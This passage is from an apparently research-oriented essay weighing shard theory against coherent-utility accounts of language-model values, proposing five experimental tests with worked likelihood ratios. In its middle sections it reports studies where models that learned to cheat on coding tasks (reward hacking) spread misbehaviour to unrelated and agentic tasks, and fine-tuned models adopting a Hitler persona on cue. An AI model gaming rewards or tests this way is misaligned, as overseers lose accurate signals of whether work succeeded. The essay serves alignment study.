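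This is better evidence for contextual values than a change of answers in a setting the model was not trained for, because the researchers knew in advance which context should matter. A single stable ranking explains it poorly, because a model that wanted to do harm would have no reason to do so mainly when the prompt involved fishing. A narrow link between fish and poison doesn't explain it either, since the misaligned answers concerned boredom, money and dinner guests. The pattern-matching account therefore needs a broader association between the sea and harmful text of any kind. Dubiński and colleagues lean towards the persona account, suggesting that models learn "conditional personas" and that the cue brings out a different character.

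The triggers were less orderly than shard theory would suggest. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, and nearly always did with it. But "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had the same effect. On Chan's account, shards attach mostly to concepts, so an instruction and its negation should not have the same effect. The trigger seems to depend on shared words, as the pattern-matching account predicts, but the behaviour it triggers is as broad as a character.

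Knowing the models' whole training history let the researchers predict the broad pattern of behavior, but not the response to a particular prompt. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, although they differed only in the random element of training.

All of these models learned by imitating examples, whereas a shard, by definition, comes from reinforcement. The closest experiment with reinforcement learning is in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved on unrelated ones, according to the summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models safety training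 on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misbehaviour disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues removed the rest by adding agent tasks to the safety training.

In this case, reinforcement in one context changed behaviour there and left much of it unchanged in another, as shard theory predicts. But the cheating had first spread from coding to unrelated tasks, and the theory doesn't specify when a disposition will spread. A single motive could also produce the result. A model that aimed only to do whatever training rewards in each kind of task would behave well in chat after safety training in chat, and would behave better on agent tasks once training included them.

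*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found that cheating spread much less to other behavior. The model learned context-dependent ways to cheat and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become more broadly misaligned. Its behavior was mostly directed at success or reward that was fairly easy to get. Either a single motive, expressed wherever doing so is advantageous, or a set of separate habits would produce this pattern. Without a broader change in what the model pursued, there is little reason to call those habits values.

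## Observations that would favour contextual values

All the accounts allow answers to change with the prompt, so a test is useful only if they predict different results in advance. Some critics doubt that shard theory can yet make such predictions.

### A language or a theory

One critic on the Alignment Forum argued that the proponents of shard theory were building a language they might later use to state a theory. The critic compared it with the notation and diagrams of causal inference, which help researchers state causal claims precisely but are not causal claims. In the critic's view, one could replace "shard" with "value" in the founding essay and lose very little.

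Turner conceded that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake, since it did not yet make precise predictions, but offered an informal one. Suppose an agent learns to solve mazes in which the exit is always red and in the right half. Turner expects it to acquire one component that steers it right and another that steers it towards red things. In new mazes, the agent would go towards any red squares it saw, and otherwise go right.

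Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, complained that shard theory is not even a hypothesis, because it mostly restates the common assumption that a neural network is a set of heuristics. Turner replied that this assumption suggests many shallow statistical rules side by side, whereas shard theory is about rules that link together and gradually build up intelligence. Another critic pointed out that shard theory begins with simple rules, such as going to any diamond nearby, and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, without explaining how the rules become agents. Turner agreed that this gap was substantial.

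These are fair criticisms of the theory as its proponents have stated it, but people can use a language to make falsifiable claims. The table lists five proposed tests of such claims, drawn partly from existing experiments. The predictions are inferred from the accounts, so an account's defenders might dispute those in its column.

| Test | Contextual values | One ranking with error | One ranking, context as information | Pattern matching | Persona |
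|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vary only which contexts carry reward | Choices shift as the rewards predict | No shift tied to context | Shift, if rewards taught the model what each context calls for | Shift follows familiar wording | Shift, along with other traits |
| 2. Predict new contexts from a few value sets | Better than one ranking | No better | No better, once inferred facts are included | Better only where the text is familiar | Better, with one set per character |
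| 3. State what the context implies | Much of the shift remains | Only a fixed bias remains | Shift disappears | Much remains | Much remains |
| 4. Offer trades between contexts | Often refuses both | Rarely refuses both | Rarely refuses both | Depends on the wording | Refuses both if the characters differ |
| 5. Suppress one value internally | Effect only where that value is active | Same effect everywhere | Same effect wherever the facts are the same | Knowledge of the value suffers too | Other traits change too |

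### Test 1: forecasting shifts from rewards

Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same written answers to medical and investment questions, where half of the answers to each kind of question are cautious and half are bold. The medical-caution copy would receive reward for cautious medical answers and bold investment answers, and the investment-caution copy for the opposite. The texts and the total reward for caution would be the same for both copies, so they would differ only in whether caution was rewarded on medical or investment questions.

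The answers have to be fixed in advance because in ordinary reinforcement learning a model learns from text it writes itself, so the two copies would soon be learning from different texts.

The researcher then picks 20 new contexts and forecasts which copy will be more cautious in each. If someone asks about a limping dog, the medical-caution copy should be more cautious. If someone asks about a pension, the investment-caution copy should be. If the context of past rewards makes no difference, each forecast has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose that a theory expects 80% of its forecasts to succeed, and that 16 of the 20 do. The likelihood ratio is

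$$\frac{0.8^{16}\times 0.2^{4}}{0.5^{20}} \approx 47$$

That would move someone from even odds to about 98% confidence in the theory over chance. Each success in place of a failure multiplies the ratio by four. With 14 successes the ratio is only about 3, and with 13 it falls to 0.7, which slightly favours chance.

The figure of 47 assumes that the forecasts succeed or fail independently. If they came in groups of four that always succeeded or failed together, the 16 successes would count as only 4 out of 5, and the ratio would fall to 2.6. Chance is also a weak baseline. If a pattern-matching theorist had expected 70% of the same forecasts to succeed, the ratio between the two theories would be 1.7.

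The best contexts are those where the theories predict different directions. For example, a surgeon who asks where to invest uses medical words in a financial question. If the wording is the trigger, the medical-caution copy should be more cautious, but if shards attach to concepts, as Chan's thesis holds, the investment-caution copy should be. Dubiński and colleagues found that an instruction and its negation often had the same effect, which suggests that some of a shard theorist's predictions here could be wrong.

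Brown and Young have already made forecasts of this kind for maze agents. Their rules for how training changes values, fitted only to agents trained without distracting objects, also predicted the preferences of agents trained with them. They tried a version in which the value of one feature could depend on another, a simple form of context dependence, and it predicted no better. That version also left out how training on one feature affects the value of others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding context dependence.

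Brown and Young trained one agent for each history, which is risky for this kind of test. Chan pointed out that small networks trained on the same arithmetic data can learn different internal solutions, depending only on their random starting values. Researchers should train several copies on each set of rewards and forecast their average behaviour.

A coherent agent could also pass this test by learning that investment clients like boldness and giving each client what they like. Success would count strongly against the view that the model has a single ranking and departs from it only through error, but Test 3 would have to address the possibility of an agent that infers what its clients like.

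### Test 2: predicting new contexts from a few value sets

Several rankings can fit any record of choices, so the contextual-values account is informative only if a few rankings, fixed in advance, predict choices in contexts that were not used to fit them.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) carried out part of this test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of items in four lists of 50. The models had to choose which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They repeated each comparison in four wordings and both orders.

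They first tested whether one ranking was enough. If a chooser adds the same kind of random error to every item's score, and prefers *i* to *j* and *j* to *k* at least half the time, its choice probabilities must satisfy

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

The models broke this rule too often for sampling noise to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can account for the choices.

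That conclusion is too strong for the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering*, which allows a different amount of error for each outcome. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The best beats the middle one 92% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 63% of the time. The rule then requires the best to beat the worst at least 92% of the time. The best beats the worst only 74% of the time, even though there is just one ranking.

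Some of the violations are harder to explain as random error. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Normally distributed errors around a single ranking cannot produce such a cycle in the long run, however large they are.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, which assumes that each answer comes from one ranking picked at random with fixed probabilities. The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. They also calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 2 if two rankings share the choices equally and close to 1 if one dominates. For the runaway car, this number ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

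But the mixture also helped with factual questions. The effective number of rankings was 4.5 for Qwen 2.5 14B on half-lives and 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B on city populations. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, but attribute the extra rankings on moral questions to plural values. They acknowledge that they have not validated the rankings independently. The same confusion could also produce extra rankings on moral questions.

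Their mixture also picks a ranking at random, with no rule linking rankings to contexts. For a full test, a researcher would fit two or three rankings to choices in some contexts and have people who had not seen the answers decide which ranking should govern each new context. The researcher would then compare the resulting predictions with those of a single ranking whose amount of error may vary by context. Running the same procedure on city populations would show how much of any improvement comes from muddled knowledge.

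*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* contains the most promising result so far. When three language models answered standard questionnaires about dividing money, they gave their own earnings and a partner's about equal weight. In three games about shared resources, the weight on the partner fell almost to zero. Behavioural models fitted to one game also had some predictive value in the others without refitting. One set of values for questionnaires and another for games would explain both findings.

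The researchers expected questionnaires to predict play poorly, but they did not forecast which way the two would differ. Results also differed somewhat between games, since all three models gave the environment more weight in a game about preventing a collective loss than in one about overusing a common resource. A coherent agent might also play to win because it takes winning to be the purpose of a game.

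### Test 3: stating what the context implies

The control proposed earlier for the vlog task, which gives the same reader and purpose in every prompt, is one version of this test. A researcher could extend it by contradicting what the context usually implies. Suppose a model favours lesser-known countries in vlog scripts. The researcher could add to the prompt that this channel's viewers want conventional choices. An agent that aims to please its audience should then choose more conventionally for this vlog than for a neutral task. If the vlog format itself activates a value, the model should still tend to favour lesser-known countries, though concern for the viewers might partly offset this.

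Another condition in the game study comes close to this test. The prompts told the models what to care about, and the fitted values followed the instructions fairly well in every setting, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the questionnaires. But part of the difference between settings remained, because when the instructions implied a weight of one third on money, the average fitted weight was 0.47 in the games and 0.29 in the questionnaires. This slightly favours contextual values, since stating the priorities did not fully override the effect of the setting. However, the instructions described the priorities in words, which a model could reasonably interpret differently in a game than in a questionnaire.

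*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* shows how easily such a test can go wrong. Without information cards, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. For GPT-4.1, four cards reduced this gap from 62 points to 4. At first sight, the cards seem to have replaced whatever the wording conveyed.

But most of the cards contained reasons against the gamble. GPT-4.1 already chose the safe option almost every time under gain wording, so arguments for safety could raise only the share of safe choices under the other wording, which went from 38% to 96%. The gap would have shrunk even if the wording had mattered as much as before. The format of the prompt also changed when cards became available. A better test would use statements that favour neither option, and choices on which the model starts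 near an even split.

It would also need more data. The main comparison had about 120 answers per wording for each combination of model and number of cards. When answers are split almost evenly, that leaves a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on the gap between wordings. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 770 answers per wording. These should cover many different questions, because repeating one question gives little information about others.

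### Test 4: trades between contexts

An agent with a single ranking of outcomes should be able to trade a little of what matters in its current task for more of what matters in another. Suppose a model repairs a user's software at night and edits their newsletter in the morning. Its earlier choices show that it values repairing faults in the first job and correcting errors in the second.

At night the model can repair 10 faults, or repair 9 and leave a note that lets the morning session correct 5 extra errors. In the morning it can correct 10 errors, or correct 9 and leave a note that lets the next night's session repair 5 extra faults. The user describes both offers in advance and leaves the decisions to the model.

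Let a repaired fault be worth 1 and a corrected error be worth λ. An agent with one utility function accepts the night trade if

$$9 + 5\lambda > 10, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \lambda > 0.2$$

and the morning trade if

$$9\lambda + 5 > 10\lambda, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \lambda < 5$$

No value of λ leads it to refuse both trades. Refusing both yields 10 repaired faults and 10 corrected errors, whereas accepting both yields 14 of each. But if the model's concern for the newsletter is inactive at night and its concern for the software is inactive in the morning, it will refuse both. According to coherence arguments, a capable agent should avoid dominated strategies like this one.

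Occasional double refusals could be mistakes. If a model with one ranking makes independent errors in 10% of its choices, it will refuse both trades at most 9% of the time. Even at higher error rates, this figure cannot exceed 25% if the error rate is the same in both jobs and below one half.

A dislike of interrupting a task could also produce double refusals. The researcher can check for this by offering the model a choice between 10 repairs now and 9 repairs now plus a note that enables 5 extra repairs later. If the model also refuses this trade, it is neglecting future sessions in general, and its refusals provide little evidence about the newsletter.

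A shard theorist can reply that describing the night trade mentions the newsletter, which may activate the concern for it. Shard theory allows for this, because a memory of juice can activate the juice-shard. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a grid world always collected a key when it needed one to unlock a door. With the door gone, the key was useless but still influenced the agent's behaviour. Something that resembles a goal may therefore be enough to attract a model, although an association between keys and picking them up would have the same effect.

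The test can still measure how much mentioning the newsletter affects the model's choices. One version of the offer could refer to the newsletter only by a code the model has already learned, and another could describe the readers whom the errors would mislead. If the model's concern for the newsletter depends on cues, it should accept more trades when the offer is more vivid. An agent with one utility function should respond to the terms of the trade regardless of vividness, provided every version states the same facts.

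If even a brief mention fully activates the other value, the model will accept the same trades a coherent agent would. A shard theorist could still say that the model contains separate shards, but each would influence any plan that affected it, so the model's choices would not be evidence for contextual values.

Peli, who analysed the maze-solving network's choices with Turner, suspected that its priorities changed as it moved through a single maze. It might then set off for one goal and abandon it on the way, even though the maze stayed the same. Statistics from the square where the routes divide cannot show this because they capture only one moment. Peli also described a fairly simple utility function that might explain the main results, but doubted that it would predict the details. The function assigns value to being close to the corner and touching the cheese, discounts future value,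 and omits the fact that reaching the cheese ends the game.

### Test 5: suppressing one value

Before experimenting on that network, Turner posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* under the forum name TurnTrout and invited readers to record forecasts. One question was whether the team could edit the network's activity so that the network reached the cheese much less often, without reducing its success at reaching the corner by more than a quarter. Turner committed to publishing the results whatever they were.

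One reader gave this method a 92% chance of halving the network's success at reaching the cheese and a 55% chance of reducing it by 99%. The reader gave a 0.5% chance that the network planned for a single objective, but entered no number for "several contextually activated goals", writing that it depended on the definition. Researchers must settle that definition before they can test language models for such goals.

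One definition of a contextual value depends on how the effect of an edit to the model varies with context. Suppose researchers find internal activity that seems to support a model's concern for privacy. They suppress it and present choices between privacy and convenience in legal work, travel advice and fiction. If privacy is one term in a fixed utility function, its weight should fall by the same amount in every context. If it is a contextual value that is active only in legal work, suppressing it should change the legal choices and leave the others unchanged, even those that involve privacy.

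The researchers also have to show that the edit removed a motive, not knowledge. The edited model should still be able to identify what counts as private and predict what a person who cares about privacy would choose. If it cannot, the edit has damaged the concept, much as subtracting the cheese vector may have hidden the cheese. If the model's humour, confidence and politics change along with its attitude to privacy, the edit may have weakened a character, as the persona account would predict.

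Suppressing one value should leave the others working. If a model loses its concern for privacy but keeps its concern for honesty in legal work, it has at least two parts that can work independently. The evidence would be stronger if suppressing honesty also left privacy intact, because the first result alone could mean that privacy is just easier to disrupt.

Even a perfect result would not show that reinforcement created these parts. Researchers could run the test on copies with known reward records, such as the medical-caution copy, and see whether an edit that removes its medical caution leaves its investment choices unchanged.

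### Agentic shards and growing coherence

All five tests look for signs of divided values, but shard theory does not predict that a mature system will show them. Chan's 2022 list includes the thesis that agentic shards, which pursue a specific goal strategically in every context, will seize power. For example, a shard for staying healthy might steer someone away from the sweet shop. The shard for sweets would then never become active, so it would receive no reinforcement and gradually lose influence.

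Chan illustrates this with a toy model in which each shard has a score and the agent follows it with a probability given by the softmax rule. Two shards with equal scores each control half of the decisions. If the strategic shard's score rises by 3 and the other's stays the same, the strategic shard controls 95% of them, and if it rises by 5, over 99%.

Turner thinks a wide range of shard-based minds would end up maximising expected utility. In Turner's example, someone who cares about both dogs and diamonds might daydream about dogs at work and end up with fewer of both. Given time and the ability to change themselves, the two shards would settle on a way of deciding that avoids such losses.

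Incoherent behaviour in current models therefore supports shard theory, but coherent behaviour in later models would not necessarily count against it. A later forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, took up this problem. The person who started it had once objected that shard theory would not hold for long because an agentic shard would take control, but then noticed that Chan lists this as part of the theory. They remained unsure whether the theory was meant to describe only an intermediate stage. A participant replied that it describes current language models fairly well but does not rule out later ones becoming maximisers, which the participant saw as the default result of greater intelligence and reflection.

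Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a different route to coherence, in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only when it promotes welfare, and begin to lie whenever lying is useful. Ngo thinks discussions of shards tend to overlook this kind of change, which can leave a once powerful shard with almost no influence.

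On Ngo's account, simplicity competes with conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values. Values can also become narrower. If an AI that wants resources is trained only in settings where money is the only resource, it may end up wanting only money. Ngo expects AIs may systematise their values much less than people do, partly because neural networks have fewer limits on size and data than brains and so are under less pressure to simplify.

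One commenter doubted that an agent would systematise its values. If it cares about three things and finds a single principle that generates them, it can use the principle as a shortcut and still care about the three things. Ngo replied that the original values often leave conflicts unsettled, and may not even determine what counts as a lie, so a capable mind has a reason to revise them. Another commenter suggested that the agent could settle each conflict by adding an exception, much as chess experts learn finer rules with more exceptions as they improve. If values develop in the same way, the values of more capable models will depend more on context.

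These arguments lead to different forecasts only if someone attaches dates to them. For example, a shard theorist could predict that by the end of 2028 the strongest public models from three named developers will each refuse both trades in Test 4 at least 30% of the time, after passing the check with repairs alone. If the models accepted nearly all such trades, the theorist could not explain this by saying that agentic shards had taken over early.

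Suppose a coherent-agent theorist gives an 80% chance that the models will be coherent by that date. If a shard theorist gives 50%, the outcome can't count much for or against shard theory. The likelihood ratio for shard theory will be 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, if the models are coherent, and 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, if they are not. If the shard theorist instead gives 10%, these ratios will be 0.125 and 4.5.

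Anyone who expects one value to take over early should use the training record to predict which one. How that value wins also affects what we should observe. In Chan's account, the losing shard weakens because the agent avoids the situations that activate it, so putting the agent in those situations should revive the old value for a while. In Ngo's account, the agent keeps the old value as a means to the new one, so it should drop the old value whenever it stops being useful, even in situations where it used to be strong.

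### What would count against contextual values

Failure in Test 1 would count against shard theory's claim about reinforcement, but less against the wider contextual-values account, which allows several values to come from ordinary text. The strongest evidence against the wider account would be a single ranking, fitted in one context, that predicts choices in unfamiliar contexts as well as several rankings do. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted rankings predicted held-out survey choices very well, but those choices came from the same kind of survey, so the result does not show that the rankings would predict choices in unfamiliar contexts.

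Consistent exchange rates would be stronger evidence for coherent agents than a consistent ranking, because Trhlik and colleagues found that the rates varied between tasks even when the broad ranking did not. Suppose forced choices imply that a corrected error is worth half a repaired fault. A coherent agent should then give up one repair for three corrections, but not for one, both at night and in the morning. Varying the number of corrections offered would show exactly when the agent begins to accept.

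Suppose there are ten possible points, and the coherent-agent account gives an 80% chance that the observed one will be within one step of its prediction. If a contextual-values theorist can say only that all ten are equally likely, the chance is 30%. Five successes with five unrelated pairs of goods would then give a likelihood ratio of

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^5 \approx 135$$

in favour of the coherent agent. A contextual-values theorist could reduce this by making a more definite prediction, but would then have more to lose if it failed.

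The case for a single utility function would be even stronger if the same exchange rates predicted how hard a model worked when it wasn't asked to judge outcomes.
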